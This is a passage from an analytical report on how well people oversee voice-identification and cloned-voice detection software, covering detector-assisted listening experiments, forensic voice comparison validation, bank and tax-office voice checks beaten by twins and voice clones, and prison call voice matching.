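The test was deliberately hard, with clones that closely matched the target's voice and had good sound quality. Half of the recordings were genuine. After a short introduction and a quiz, 91 people gave 8,372 answers. For each recording, they first decided whether it was real or fake and stated how confident they were. The screen then showed the machine's verdict, sometimes with a brief reason, and they could revise their answer and their confidence. They knew the machine was right 87.7% of the time.

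People's accuracy rose from 72.6% before they saw the machine's verdict to 79.4% afterwards. The last column of the table gives the result of a variant in which the machine could overrule the person.

| What the caller did | Person alone | After seeing the verdict | Machine can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke normally | 52.2% | 66.7% | 88.4% |
| Said foreign words | 58.5% | 71.3% | 85.4% |
| Spoke softly | 61.8% | 63.4% | 66.5% |
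| Whispered | 69.6% | 78.1% | 81.7% |
| Cupped a hand over the mouth | 84.9% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| Talked over a song with lyrics | 90.2% | 90.7% | 89.1% |
| Average of all ten tasks and normal speech | 72.6% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The task callers were given affected people's accuracy more than the machine's help did. People were barely better than chance with normal speech, but when callers talked over a song, they were right nine times out of ten without any help. A well-chosen task could therefore help a worker who has no detector.

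People who were wrong switched to the machine's right answer 45.4% of the time (781 of 1,720 cases), while people who were right switched to its wrong answer 29.8% of the time (216 of 726). The verdict helped overall partly because it was usually right, so there were more cases where it could correct people than mislead them. Giving a reason made no significant difference to how often people corrected their mistakes.

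People were still less accurate than the machine. Judging from the published counts, their final answers went against it roughly three or four times as often when it was wrong as when it was right. By the override condition in the section on arithmetic, that ratio must be more than seven for people to be more accurate than a machine that is right 87.7% of the time.

Agreement with the machine raised people's confidence whether the shared answer was right or wrong. Confidence rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points when both were right and 8.8 when both were wrong. Automation bias can strengthen a mistaken belief even when it doesn't change the person's answer. A supervisor therefore can't use a worker's confidence to decide which confirmed matches need another look.

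### When the machine can overrule the person

In the variant, the final decision was whichever answer had the higher confidence, the worker's or the machine's. If a worker was 60% sure that a caller was genuine and the machine classified the voice as fake with 80% confidence, the call would count as fake, but if the worker was 90% sure, it would count as genuine.

The machine's confidence depended on how far a recording's score was from the threshold. It was often lower than people's confidence, even though the machine was more accurate, so the researchers rescaled it, which let them choose how often the machine's decision was used instead of a person's. At the setting they highlight, people made 56% of the decisions and the machine made 44%, and accuracy was 84.5% (84.3% in the breakdown by task).

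The machine alone would still have done better, at 87.7%. In this experiment, accuracy was lowest when people had the final say, higher when they made a share of the decisions, and highest when they made none. The 88.4% accuracy for normal speech also calls for caution, because the same scoring method could hardly tell normal speech from its clone in the full collection of recordings. Without normal speech, the variant averages 83.7%, so the overall result does not depend on normal speech.

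This arrangement reverses the usual idea of oversight, because the software overrides the person. A bank could hold a payment when the software's result differs from the person's judgment, while someone checks the caller's identity another way. If the bank let the software reject callers outright, those decisions might lack meaningful human involvement in the legal sense.

### Newer voice generators

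Spoken tasks help detect cloned voices only while voice generators do them badly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) introduced the method for phone calls and named it after the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. When Mittal and colleagues repeated its nine tasks with a newer voice converter, six no longer worked well. They dropped clapping, for example, partly because the converter turned claps into bursts of noise that their software wrongly classified as real claps.

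Unlike the newer system, the older one compares the caller's voice before and during the task, so an impostor cannot switch off the cloning software just to perform it. This comparison works only if the task leaves the voice recognisable, so whispering would be a poor choice.

Research systems can now make many of the sounds that once seemed difficult. *Modeling, Scaling, and Decoding* (2026) describes a generator that makes several versions of a requested nonverbal sound and selects the best. *Toward Natural Emotional Text-To-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression Control* (2026) presents training data meant to let users control details such as the length of a laugh. Asking a caller to laugh or sigh is therefore becoming a weaker test. Random tasks with a short deadline may remain useful for longer, because neither system was built to impersonate a caller live and producing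 several versions takes time.

The results of Mittal and colleagues give reason to doubt their argument that some task will always defeat cloning software because it does not simulate the physics of the human vocal tract. They attribute the converter's trouble with high-pitched speech to a lack of such speech in its training data, which developers can add without simulating the vocal tract. A bank that adopts spoken tasks would have to keep testing them against new software, including commercial products, and replace any tasks that stop working.

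### Training and feedback

Practice seems to help a little. In the game run by Müller and Choong, players learned the right answer after every recording. Accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15 rounds, and it stopped improving after about 20. Practice may not explain all of this gain, because better players may have been more likely to continue. Only 136 of the 1,768 players were still playing by round 50.

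A controlled experiment found no clear benefit from a short lesson. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of stories labelled as human or AI, and tested them on new sentences before and after. Their ability to recognise human speech rose by the equivalent of going from about 58% to 61% correct, which was not statistically significant. The lesson did change their bias, perhaps because learning that two-thirds of the recordings were artificial made them readier to answer "AI". At a bank, a change like that would make staff more suspicious of honest callers without making them much better at detecting cloned voices.

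After the lesson, recordings of brain activity did show different responses to human and AI speech. Longer training might teach people to use those differences, but the experiment did not test this.

Feedback on particular examples has a larger effect, though it may not carry over to new ones. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people two sets of 40 videos, half of them fake, and revealed the right answer after each judgment. When participants judged the same videos again, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. They still got almost a third wrong, even though they had been told every answer. They missed fewer fakes the second time, but they mistook real videos for fakes as often as before and changed some right answers to wrong ones. The fakes included altered faces as well as voices, so the figures do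 not apply directly to phone calls.

General security training has shown no benefit either. Bhatti and colleagues tested 22 people on 16 recordings. The nine who had attended a cybersecurity awareness programme misjudged 9.6 recordings on average, compared with 10 for the whole group. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, and the programmes may not have covered synthetic voices.

A worker who suspects that a voice is cloned may still do what the caller asks. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a study of 4,100 people, found that the caller's persuasiveness was the strongest predictor of whether people would comply, regardless of whether they thought the caller was human or AI. A bank might therefore gain more by training staff to complete an independent identity check, however convincing the caller is, than by training them to recognize cloned voices, but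 none of these experiments compared the two.

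## Forensic laboratories: supervision by trained examiners

Unlike a call-centre worker, a forensic examiner can spend days on two recordings, build a test for a single case and decline to give a conclusion. Human oversight in this field is fullest in human-supervised automatic comparison, where software measures the voices and computes a likelihood ratio, and an expert makes the surrounding decisions. *Essential scientific literature for human-supervised automatic approaches to forensic speaker recognition* (2021), from OSAC, the US committees that develop forensic standards, describes this approach for evidence in court but does not cover police searches for leads.

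In an INTERPOL survey published in 2016, 44 law-enforcement agencies said they could compare voices (cited in Morrison and Enzinger, 2019, *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*). Twenty used human-supervised software, and 25 relied on experts who listened, measured features of pronunciation and then judged the result. Some did both. Half the agencies reported an "identification", an "exclusion" or an inconclusive result, and only ten gave numerical likelihood ratios.

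### From two recordings to a likelihood ratio

The examiner first decides whether the case is suitable. In *A Framework for Performing Forensic and Investigatory Speaker Comparisons Using Automated Methods*, Marks (2017) has examiners make a technical assessment of the recordings and decide whether to proceed before they begin any analysis. He warns that anyone can get a result by clicking a few buttons, even though the software remains fragile outside the conditions its developers had in mind.

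The examiner notes how long each person speaks, how noisy the recordings are and how the microphone, phone line and file compression have changed the sound. How a person speaks also matters. When Hughes and colleagues asked six phoneticians to speak at a high pitch, the system did worst with the man who also raised his larynx, a change the researchers could hear on the recordings. An examiner with phonetic training could notice such a change before running the software.

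The examiner then cuts out other speakers, overlapping talk and long silences, which already involves some judgment about voices. If the examiner attributes another person's sentence to the speaker of interest, the software will analyse a mixture of two people's speech, and tests on cleanly separated recordings won't reveal the mistake.

The examiner next defines the relevant population, the group that the unknown speaker would come from if he were not the suspect, such as men with a general Canadian accent. The likelihood ratio depends on how unusual the shared features are in that group. In an example by Morrison and Enzinger using simulated pitch data, an unknown voice averaging 99 hertz gives a likelihood ratio of 3.1 in favour of the suspect being the speaker. If the population's average pitch were 10 hertz higher, the ratio would be 6.7, and if it were 10 hertz lower, 1.9. The two voices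 are the same in all three cases, so an examiner who picks the wrong population can more than double the apparent strength of the evidence.

The examiner now needs pairs of recordings of other people from that population. One recording in each pair should resemble the crime recording and the other the suspect's, with similar noise, phone line and length. The examiner uses some of these recordings to calibrate the system, so that its scores become likelihood ratios, and others to validate it, which means measuring its accuracy on speakers not used in its training or calibration. The length of the recordings can make a large difference. The system that Basu and colleagues compared with listeners had a Cllr (lower is better) of 0.42 on their 15-second clips, but 0.21 in an earlier validation with more and longer recordings.

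*The impact in forensic voice comparison of lack of calibration* (Morrison, 2018) examines a New South Wales case in which a practitioner skipped some of these steps. The practitioner represented the wider population with high-quality recordings that did not match the suspect's. The practitioner also did not calibrate the system and reported no tests under the conditions of the case. When Morrison tested a replica of the system, it performed very poorly. A calibrated version with matching recordings did much better.

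The examiner runs the software on the case recordings and reports the likelihood ratio only after validation. According to OSAC, the examiner cannot predict how the earlier choices will affect the result, or steer it once the software is running. The examiner decides what question to use the system for and whether it is suitable for that question, and can withhold the result but not adjust it. An examiner could still influence the reported result by trying several populations and choosing the ratio they liked best, so a laboratory should record the choices before anyone runs the comparison.

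### The 2021 consensus on validation

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) sets out when a system is good enough for its output to be used in court. Its 13 authors include scientists at German and Dutch government laboratories, and seven other specialists support the document. The recommendations have no legal force, and they apply only to systems that give numerical likelihood ratios.

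An examiner may rely on an existing validation if its population and recording conditions are close enough to those of the case. Otherwise, the examiner may be able to estimate the system's performance from several existing validations, or can carry out a new one. If neither is possible, the examiner should stop. The examiner must judge whether the test recordings are close enough, and should tell the court that this is a judgment, give the reasons for it and describe the recordings fully enough for another expert to check it.

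The examiner should then look for signs of poor calibration. A Cllr above 1 is one sign, but a poorly calibrated system can also have a Cllr below 1. Suppose a system gives only likelihood ratios of 9 or 1/9, and the ratio supports the correct conclusion for 90% of same-speaker pairs and 90% of different-speaker pairs. This system is perfectly calibrated and has a Cllr of 0.47. Multiplying every ratio by three would overstate the evidence against every suspect threefold, but would raise the Cllr only to 0.55.

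This kind of error is easier to see on a Tippett plot, which has one curve for the likelihood ratios of the same-speaker test pairs and another for those of the different-speaker pairs. If the ratios are all too high, both curves lie too far to the right. An examiner who finds poor calibration by either method should not go on to compare the recordings from the case.

The plot also helps the examiner check the final result. If the test pairs gave ratios between 1/1,000 and 100 but the case recordings gave 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would suspect a mistake, such as test recordings from the wrong population. The examiner thus questions the system's answer by comparing it with the validation results rather than by listening for a resemblance.

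The consensus sets a low standard for accuracy. Any well-calibrated system with a Cllr below 1 is acceptable, because weak evidence can still be useful. For example, three independent pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 4 each have a combined ratio of 64. The low standard is reasonable in a trial, because the court combines the voice evidence with other evidence, and a poor but well-calibrated system mostly gives ratios near 1, which have little effect. Such a system would not be adequate for a bank that admits callers by voice alone.

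### When the recordings are too poor

In *R v Flynn*, the English case mentioned earlier, phonetic experts declined to compare the voices. Basu and colleagues recount that the poor quality of the recordings was also one reason the Court of Appeal ruled that the trial court should not have admitted police officers' testimony that they recognised the speakers. An examiner who declines a comparison can keep a misleading likelihood ratio out of a trial, but cannot stop less qualified people, such as the jurors in that case, from trying it by ear.

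### Whether experts should add their own listening

The main dispute in the field is about what an examiner should do after the software produces a likelihood ratio. Morrison and Enzinger want the examiner to report the ratio directly. They argue that conclusions drawn by ear are hard to explain or repeat, vulnerable to bias and slow to test. If an examiner adjusts the ratio after listening, testing the software no longer shows how accurate the evidence is, and the laboratory has to test the examiner's final conclusions. Basu and colleagues, who include Morrison, warn that judges who add their own listening to a validated result will almost certainly make it less accurate. That warning rests on tests of lay people, so it does not settle the question for trained examiners.

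In *R v Slade* (2015), the English Court of Appeal considered evidence from experts who had combined an automatic result with listening and acoustic measurements, but had tested only the automatic part. The court was not satisfied with the test data or the accuracy of the automatic part, and rejected the evidence. Morrison and Enzinger point out that the original trial court had admitted untested evidence from listening.

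Supporters of combined methods argue that phoneticians hear features of a voice that the software ignores. Phoneticians can also describe these features to a court in ordinary language and play examples, whereas few people can make sense of an embedding. Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2017 that courts in Germany and Sweden were admitting automatic results together with phonetic analysis.

These supporters accept testing. In *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison* (2023), Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes propose validating methods that depend on a human expert mainly by testing the individual expert's competence. After Morrison responded, they published *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), in which they reject what they take to be his view, that there is only one acceptable way to demonstrate validity. They argue that this view contradicts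 the 2021 consensus. The consensus does not cover methods that end in an expert's judgment, so it leaves room for their approach but cannot support the claim that such methods work.

The two sides overlap more than this exchange suggests. Vincent Hughes, the 2017 study's lead author, helped write the consensus, and Joaquin Gonzalez-Rodriguez, who has studied what software misses, supports it. Morrison and Enzinger say they would prefer a subjective method if tests under relevant conditions showed it was more accurate. Morrison is also not the only one with a commercial interest, since two of the 2017 study's authors worked for J P French Associates, a private forensic laboratory in York.

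### What experts hear in the system's errors

Two research teams have asked experts to examine pairs of recordings that software got wrong. Gonzalez-Rodriguez and colleagues had two phoneticians study 18 pairs from NIST's 2010 tests in which a system had mistaken two speakers for one. The phoneticians found marked differences in every pair, in features such as creaky or breathy voice, rhythm, intonation and pronunciation. Some differences were very hard to explain if one person had made both recordings, but others could have been normal variation in one person's voice from one occasion to another. The study included no pairs from the same speaker, so it could not show how often phoneticians would find such differences between two recordings of one person.

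Hughes and colleagues (2017) tested an automatic system on 31 young men with a standard southern English accent, using a minute of high-quality speech from each recording. The best version missed one of 31 same-speaker pairs and wrongly matched 13 of 465 different-speaker pairs. In eight of the 13 false matches, the two men clearly differed in how they used their vocal folds. Typically, one had a feature such as a creaky voice and the other did not. Two practising forensic experts, working blind, then separated all the misclassified pairs and said these vocal-fold features were their main clue.

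The system's measurements mainly capture the resonances of the mouth and throat, which may explain why it missed these differences. Nine of the false matches involved two men whose tongue and mouth positions were very common in the group. Adding measurements of vowel resonances to the automatic system helped little. Across 24 combinations, the equal error rate fell slightly in eight, stayed the same in nine and rose in seven. This suggests that an expert adds most by attending to features the software does not already measure.

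The experts correctly separated all 13 falsely matched pairs, but anyone who always answered "different speakers" would have done the same. The test shows that experts can hear differences the system missed, but it does not measure how often they would reject a true match. If an examiner reviewed all 43 matches the system made and caught the 13 false ones, the examiner could wrongly reject up to 12 of the 30 true matches and still reduce the number of errors. This margin is so large only because the test had 15 times as many different-speaker pairs as same-speaker pairs. If the numbers had been equal, the examiner could have rejected no more than about 3% of the true matches without increasing errors.

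Later work on newer systems gives mixed evidence. In a 2023 study by Hughes and colleagues, six phoneticians could switch from a normal to a breathy or creaky voice with little effect on a neural-network system. This system may therefore also give little weight to the features that helped the experts in 2017. But speakers can evidently change these features at will, so a difference in them does not prove that two recordings come from different people. The 2022 study by Hughes and colleagues, described earlier, combined a newer system with lay listeners' ratings. Neither study asked experts to review a newer system's mistakes.

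To settle the dispute, researchers could give experts a mixture of the system's right and wrong answers, on recordings like those in real cases, and compare the experts' final answers with the system's. A laboratory could also combine the expert's answer with the system's by a fixed formula and validate the combination. The obstacle is the time required, since a validation with 100 pairs would take about a year at the pace of the US Secret Service team in NIST's 2010 test.

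### Knowledge of the rest of the case

An examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may hear a resemblance more readily. Morrison and Enzinger warn that the court may then count the same information twice. Suppose the other evidence, including the confession, puts the odds that the suspect spoke at 1 to 2, and the voices alone justify a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds become 5 to 2, a probability of about 71%. If the confession leads the examiner to report a ratio of 20, the odds become 10 to 1, or about 91%. The court cannot correct for this because it doesn't know how much the confession influenced the examiner.

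Supervised software reduces the risk of bias because the examiner does not choose the ratio. Bias can still affect the choice and preparation of recordings, as happened in *R v Dunstan*, a Canadian case from 2018. The dispute concerned a phone call to the police six years earlier. The recording was noisy and contained about ten seconds of speech. An audio engineer had several recordings of the suspected speaker, used the ones that sounded most like the caller, and altered their timing to make them more similar. A speech-language pathologist believed his task was to find similarities, so he did not report the differences he noticed. The judge found the engineer's comparisons unfair and unreliable, and concluded that the pathologist was not an impartial witness.

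Morrison gave evidence in the same case. To reduce bias, he prepared only the disputed recording and had an assistant prepare the known speaker's, so he did not listen to both. He calibrated and validated the system with recordings of just over 100 men who had called the same police call centre on mobile phones. The likelihood ratio was close to 1, so it hardly favoured either side.

The judge accepted that Morrison was well qualified, but she was concerned that ten seconds of speech was too little, that he had not adequately validated his correction for the six-year gap, and that the men in his sample, all police officers, might not speak like other Canadians. Morrison and Enzinger reply that the validation used equally short recordings and that the suspected speaker was himself a police officer.

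An expert who compares voices by ear has to hear both recordings and needs a different safeguard. In a procedure called blind grouping, one examiner cuts up the disputed recording, the suspect's recording and recordings of similar-sounding strangers, and labels the pieces at random. A second examiner, who does not know how many people are speaking, sorts the pieces by voice. The second examiner's mistakes with the strangers' voices show how far to trust the rest of the sorting. The first examiner has to make sure background noise or the topic of conversation does not reveal which pieces belong together.

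Examiners need to know what language the people are speaking, what equipment recorded them and how much time passed between the recordings. A colleague who knows the case could pass on these facts and withhold any confession.

### What a call centre can use

A bank worker cannot define a relevant population or study the caller's vocal folds during a call. But most of the forensic procedure takes place before anyone compares the disputed recordings, and a bank can do the equivalent work in advance. Under the 2021 consensus, examiners may validate a system for conditions they expect in future cases. A bank could likewise have a specialist who does not have to answer calls test its system on its own phone lines, with short and long calls and with the languages and accents of its customers.

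The software could then check whether each call falls within the tested conditions. If there are only two seconds of speech, or two people are talking at once, the worker's screen could show "no reliable result" instead of a match or mismatch, and the worker would use another identity check. This would give the bank an equivalent of the examiner's power to decline. The bank could also check, as examiners do, whether a score falls within the range of test results. A score far above any that genuine callers reached in testing might come from an impostor replaying the customer's enrolment recording.

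The rule that examiners should not know the other evidence in a case should not apply to call-centre workers. In a trial, the examiner assesses only the voices, and the court combines that assessment with the rest of the evidence. In a call centre, the software assesses the voice and the worker combines its result with the other evidence, so the worker needs the information that an examiner should ignore. If the bank also asks the worker to judge the voice, it should expect that judgment to be biased, because someone who has just noticed a suspicious payment is more likely to think that the caller sounds like someone other than the customer.

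## Reports from systems in use

Banks, tax offices and prisons have used voice identification for years, and some of its failures have become public. Useful questions about each failure are whether a person took part in the decision, what they saw, whether they could stop it, whether they caught the error, and who eventually found it. The answers can show how a failure happened, but not how often oversight works, because organisations seldom publish the errors they catch. If overseers at one bank catch 95 of every 100 false matches and overseers at another catch 5, but journalists hear about five uncaught errors at each, the two banks will look equally bad in the press.

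### The British tax authority

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) opened its Voice ID service in mid-January 2017, at first only to people calling about tax credits and self-assessment. HMRC's *Privacy impact assessment Voice Biometrics* (2017) is dated two months after the launch, and its table for recording who approved the safeguards is blank. An automated line compared the caller's passphrase with the stored voice and produced a confidence score. HMRC wanted to give the adviser who then took the call "greater confidence" that the caller was genuine.

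According to the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, the system confirms to the adviser that callers are who they say they are. Neither the group's case study nor HMRC's assessment describes the adviser seeing the score or questioning a match. A false match would therefore appear to the adviser as a confirmed identity. The only identification error HMRC listed as a risk was enrolling the wrong person, which it planned to prevent with staff guidance and training. It listed no measure for cases where the system mistakes an impostor for a properly enrolled customer.

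The failure that became public concerned consent. IT Pro's *HMRC 'disregards data protection', collecting 5m UK citizens' voice recordings* describes a test of the line by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Callers who answered "no" heard that it was important to repeat the phrase, and the group got past this only by saying "no" three times. According to *HMRC's worrying GDPR breach*, published by the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, HMRC did not explain how to opt out until it issued a privacy notice in July 2018 and changed the recorded message that October.

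The ICO, the data protection regulator, used its legal powers to order HMRC to delete the records it held without valid consent. In *Letter from Sir Jonathan Thompson to HMRC Data Protection Officer*, HMRC's chief executive, Jonathan Thompson (2019), wrote that these belonged to around five million customers who had enrolled before October 2018 and had not since confirmed their consent. He decided to keep the service for everyone else. Advisers were poorly placed to prevent the failure to get valid consent, because callers normally recorded their voices on the automated line before speaking to anyone. Outsiders found the fault by calling the line.

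HMRC has since added an adviser to enrolment, who is to explain the system's purpose, how HMRC stores the data and how to withdraw consent, and to transfer only callers who agree. In April 2025 the ethics group described this process as not yet operational. By July, HMRC was expanding it as a pilot. HMRC's *Voice biometrics project screening equality impact assessment* (2025), published that October, gives starting dates of 7 July for the PAYE income tax helpline and August for the two self-assessment lines, with child benefit and national insurance to follow in October and November. Having an adviser obtain consent does not help anyone notice a false match on a later call.

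HMRC told customers in the February 2025 version of its *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* that voice prints "cannot be replicated or stolen". By then, journalists had used cloned voices to get into several similar services. The notice also allows callers to record a new voice print after passing either the voice check or the security questions. A criminal who has bought the answers to those questions could replace the customer's voice print with their own unless advisers make a further check.

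People whom the system wrongly rejects have an easier remedy. HMRC gives the example of a caller with laryngitis, who will fail the voice check and answer security questions instead.

### Twins and clones

The twins the ethics group mentions fooled the bank HSBC, not the tax authority. The two services are easy to confuse because both used the phrase "my voice is my password". In 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons opened an HSBC account and enrolled his voice. His non-identical twin, Joe, then got into the account by imitating him.

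Later testers cloned their own voices. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes a successful test of Lloyds Bank in 2023 with a free service from ElevenLabs. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* describes how a Guardian Australia journalist used a free tool the same year to get into his account with Centrelink, the country's benefits service. In 2024 the BBC's Shari Vahl reported the same result at two more British banks in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*.

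| Service | Voice used | Failed attempts before success | What else the caller needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2017 | The customer's twin | 7 | Account details and date of birth |
| Lloyds Bank, 2023 | Clone made from about five minutes of speech | Several | Date of birth |
| Centrelink, 2023 | Clone made from four minutes of speech | Not reported | Customer reference number |
| Santander and Halifax, 2024 | Clone made from a radio interview | None reported | The customer's registered phone |

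At Lloyds and Santander, an automated line accepted the cloned voice before staff had spoken to the caller. The BBC's account of the HSBC test doesn't mention any staff. In that test, Joe Simmons could see his brother's balances and recent transactions, and the system offered him transfers between accounts, though he could not withdraw money. A worker who joined the call at this point could still have blocked a payment, but the impostor would already have seen the account information. Vahl describes a woman who trusted a criminal posing as her bank because he knew about her transactions.

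A human listener might not have caught the clone, since Vahl's colleagues struggled to tell it from her voice. Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues likewise mistook most clones for the real speaker. An iPad's speaker was good enough to play the recording to the bank over the phone.

The number of failed attempts was the better warning at HSBC. The system correctly rejected Joe Simmons seven times but allowed an eighth attempt. A BBC researcher deliberately failed 20 times in 12 minutes and could still try again. HSBC then limited attempts to three, according to International Business Times UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*.

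Suppose an impostor has a one-in-eight chance of success at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of getting in is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{n}$$

after *n* attempts, which gives 33% for three attempts, 66% for eight and 93% for 20. A limit of three therefore halves the success rate of someone who would otherwise have tried eight times, but it still lets in one such impostor in three. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from failure. Vice's reporter got into Lloyds after making the software read a longer text, which gave the clone a more natural rhythm.

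The tests show less about the checks made later in a call. Santander told Vahl that its further checks depend on what the customer asks for. YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* quotes Hank Jongen of Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, as promising "additional tests" when the agency notices unusual circumstances. A journalist calling about their own account may not trigger such checks, especially from a registered phone. Neither Vice nor the BBC describes an attempt to send money to a stranger, so their tests don't show whether staff would have stopped one. The tests also can't provide a success rate for impostors, since journalists are less likely to publish failed attempts.

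In response, HSBC claimed a "significant reduction" in fraud since it introduced voice checks, and Lloyds claimed a significant fall in phone-banking fraud. The BBC and Vice report no figures to support these claims. Even a real fall could have other causes, such as criminals moving from phone calls to apps, and it would not show what the staff contributed. Lloyds also said in 2023 that it had not seen fraud using synthetic voices, and Santander said in 2024 that it had not seen any fraud involving voice ID. These statements are reassuring only if the banks would recognise such fraud. A bank that records a successful clone as a genuine call will find out only when the customer complains, and may then blame a stolen phone or a leaked password.

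Lloyds told Vice that it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices. The following year, Vahl's voice clone got into an account at Halifax, which belongs to the same banking group. Her test shows that a cloned voice could still get into an account within the group, but not whether Halifax had the same countermeasures or whether they would usually work.

### Voice matching of prison calls

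American prisons and jails use voice identification to check who is on the phone. Each prisoner enters a PIN before a call, but prisoners trade, lend and steal these numbers. Software compares the voice on the call with the one stored for the PIN, and can search the other stored voices for a better match. The Intercept (2019) counted at least 200,000 stored voices nationwide. New York's prisons had stored the voices of about 92% of their nearly 50,000 prisoners.

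A person has to follow up the alerts from these systems. Investigator Pro, sold by the prison phone company Securus, flags calls as "suspicious" and gives the probability that a particular prisoner was speaking. The Appeal's *Prison Tech Company Is Questioned for Retaining ‘Voice Prints’ of People Presumed Innocent* describes how Sergeant William Pailes of the Fort Bend County jail in Texas went through one day's alerts. The software gave probabilities of 83%, 79%, 55% and 45% that the voices belonged to other detainees.

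If those percentages were accurate and the four calls unrelated, about 1.4 of the four names would be wrong on average, and the chance that at least one was wrong would be 84%. But the percentages may not be accurate. Securus claimed "near perfect fidelity" in its proposal to New York's prisons, a claim that *Listening Beyond The Bars* (2020) describes as unsubstantiated. A reviewer who sees 83% on the screen needs to know how often past identifications with that score were correct.

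The Appeal reported that Pailes's office was considering whether to send flagged recordings to prosecutors. Pailes accepted that defence lawyers could object that a match was only probable, but thought the calls could be valuable because prisoners who commit crimes by phone tend to use someone else's PIN. The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* later stated that he had sent the recordings "anyway". The Appeal did not report that he had sent them, so the case does not show an officer ignoring weak evidence.

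WUFT's *Firm Takes Steps To Keep Secretive Voice-Print Technology Used On Florida Inmates* (2019) quotes a reviewer in a Florida court case, Michael Lynch of the Alachua County Sheriff's Office. He wrote that Investigator Pro had indicated a "high probability" that a detainee was using other people's PINs to make calls, and that he and the software had separately recognised the man's voice.

The two identifications were probably not independent, because the software had already given Lynch a name, so he knew whose voice to expect when he listened. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, labeling two faces as a match was enough to make people see more resemblance between them. Lynch could have asked a colleague who did not know the name to pick the voice out from recordings of several detainees.

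Lynch may well have been right. The calls allegedly went to the man's girlfriend, his mother and a bail bondsman, which is evidence of the caller's identity that does not depend on anyone's judgment of the voice. When WUFT published its report, the detainee had just declined a plea agreement and no court had decided whether the identification was correct. The county had used the software to support charges in at least two other cases.

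The number of calls limits how carefully anyone can listen. Securus estimated that 7% of New York's prison calls would come to 1.5 million a year, which implies about 21 million in total. Neither The Intercept nor The Appeal gives an error rate, but assuming the software wrongly flagged 1% of all calls, staff would receive almost 600 false alerts a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 49 hours of staff time a day. An agency with too few reviewers would have to examine only the calls with the highest scores or those of prisoners it already suspected, so its staff would rarely see evidence that the software was wrong about anyone else.

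A prisoner whom the software misidentifies has the best reason to expose the mistake, but may never learn how the accusation arose. The elected public defender for Alachua County's circuit told The Appeal that nobody had informed her office about the technology. A county commissioner who voted for the software upgrade did not know that it included voice matching. WUFT obtained documents in which Securus urged agencies to consult its public relations office before answering journalists. A defence lawyer who doesn't know that the system exists can't ask for the score, the recording conditions or the list of other possible speakers.

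Errors could also begin at enrolment. Alachua County's contract provided for "covert" enrolment, in which detainees do not know that the system is sampling their voices. If the software takes the sample from an ordinary call and relies on the PIN to identify the speaker, the voice of a detainee who has borrowed a PIN will be stored under the owner's name. A reviewer who compared a flagged call by the PIN's owner with the stored sample would then hear two different people and confirm an accusation against the owner. The reports do not explain how Securus prevents such enrolment errors.

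Vendors now offer more automation while promising human review. In July 2026 the Texas company LEO Technologies launched Verus Voice AI, which continuously builds voice identities from prison calls. Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026) reports the company's assurance that qualified staff must evaluate findings before anyone acts on them. In the same announcement, an executive promoted the tool by saying that agencies would not be "relying on someone at a keyboard" to catch exceptions among hundreds of calls a day.

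Both statements can be true if the software finds the calls and a person then checks them. But according to The Next Web, the company also promises on its product page that searching with an uploaded voice sample will eliminate manual verification, which is hard to reconcile with a review of every finding. Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* notes that a match could affect a disciplinary investigation, a housing decision or a referral for criminal investigation. Neither publication reports who counts as qualified, how long a review should take or whether the reviewer hears the call before seeing the name.

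### Wrongful arrests after a match

None of the reports by The Intercept, The Appeal and WUFT identifies a prisoner whom voice software wrongly named. This is weak evidence that the software was accurate, because defendants and their lawyers knew so little about it. Voiceprint analysis, an older method in which an examiner compares pictures of the sound by eye, did contribute to a wrongful conviction. Scientific American's *Voice Analysis Should Be Used with Caution in Court* recounts the case of David Shawn Pope, who spent 15 years in prison for a sexual assault before DNA testing cleared him in 2001.

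Wrongful arrests after a face match are better documented, and they show what can happen even when police are supposed to treat a match only as a lead. In the first known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. The Innocence Project's *Artificial Intelligence Is Putting Innocent People at Risk of Being Incarcerated* reports that software matched grainy shop footage to his expired driving licence photograph, and that police held him for 30 hours. The search results carried disclaimers, according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Software Finally Gets Around To Getting An Innocent Person Arrested*, and the investigators could have waited, but they arrested him anyway.

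People were jailed for longer in later cases. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to identify Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, as the main suspect in a bank fraud. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reports that she spent nearly six months in jail, although bank records placed her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes. In New York in 2025, police jailed Trevis Williams for more than two days over an incident that phone tower records confirmed took place while he was in another part of the city, according to ZME Science's *NYC Man Was Jailed for Days Because of a Blurry CCTV Image*. The article puts the number of such arrests in the United States at ten or more.

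Evidence unrelated to faces exposed the errors in the Lipps and Trevis Williams cases, and investigators can often obtain such evidence before an arrest. Another officer looking at the same photographs might have agreed with the match, because the software had selected people who resembled the suspect. The same applies to voice matches, so police should look for phone, bank or work records before asking a second person to listen.

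The ten or so known wrongful arrests are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many face searches led to correct arrests or how many bad matches officers discarded. The count may also leave out people who had no phone or bank record to prove their innocence.

### Cloned voices in payment fraud

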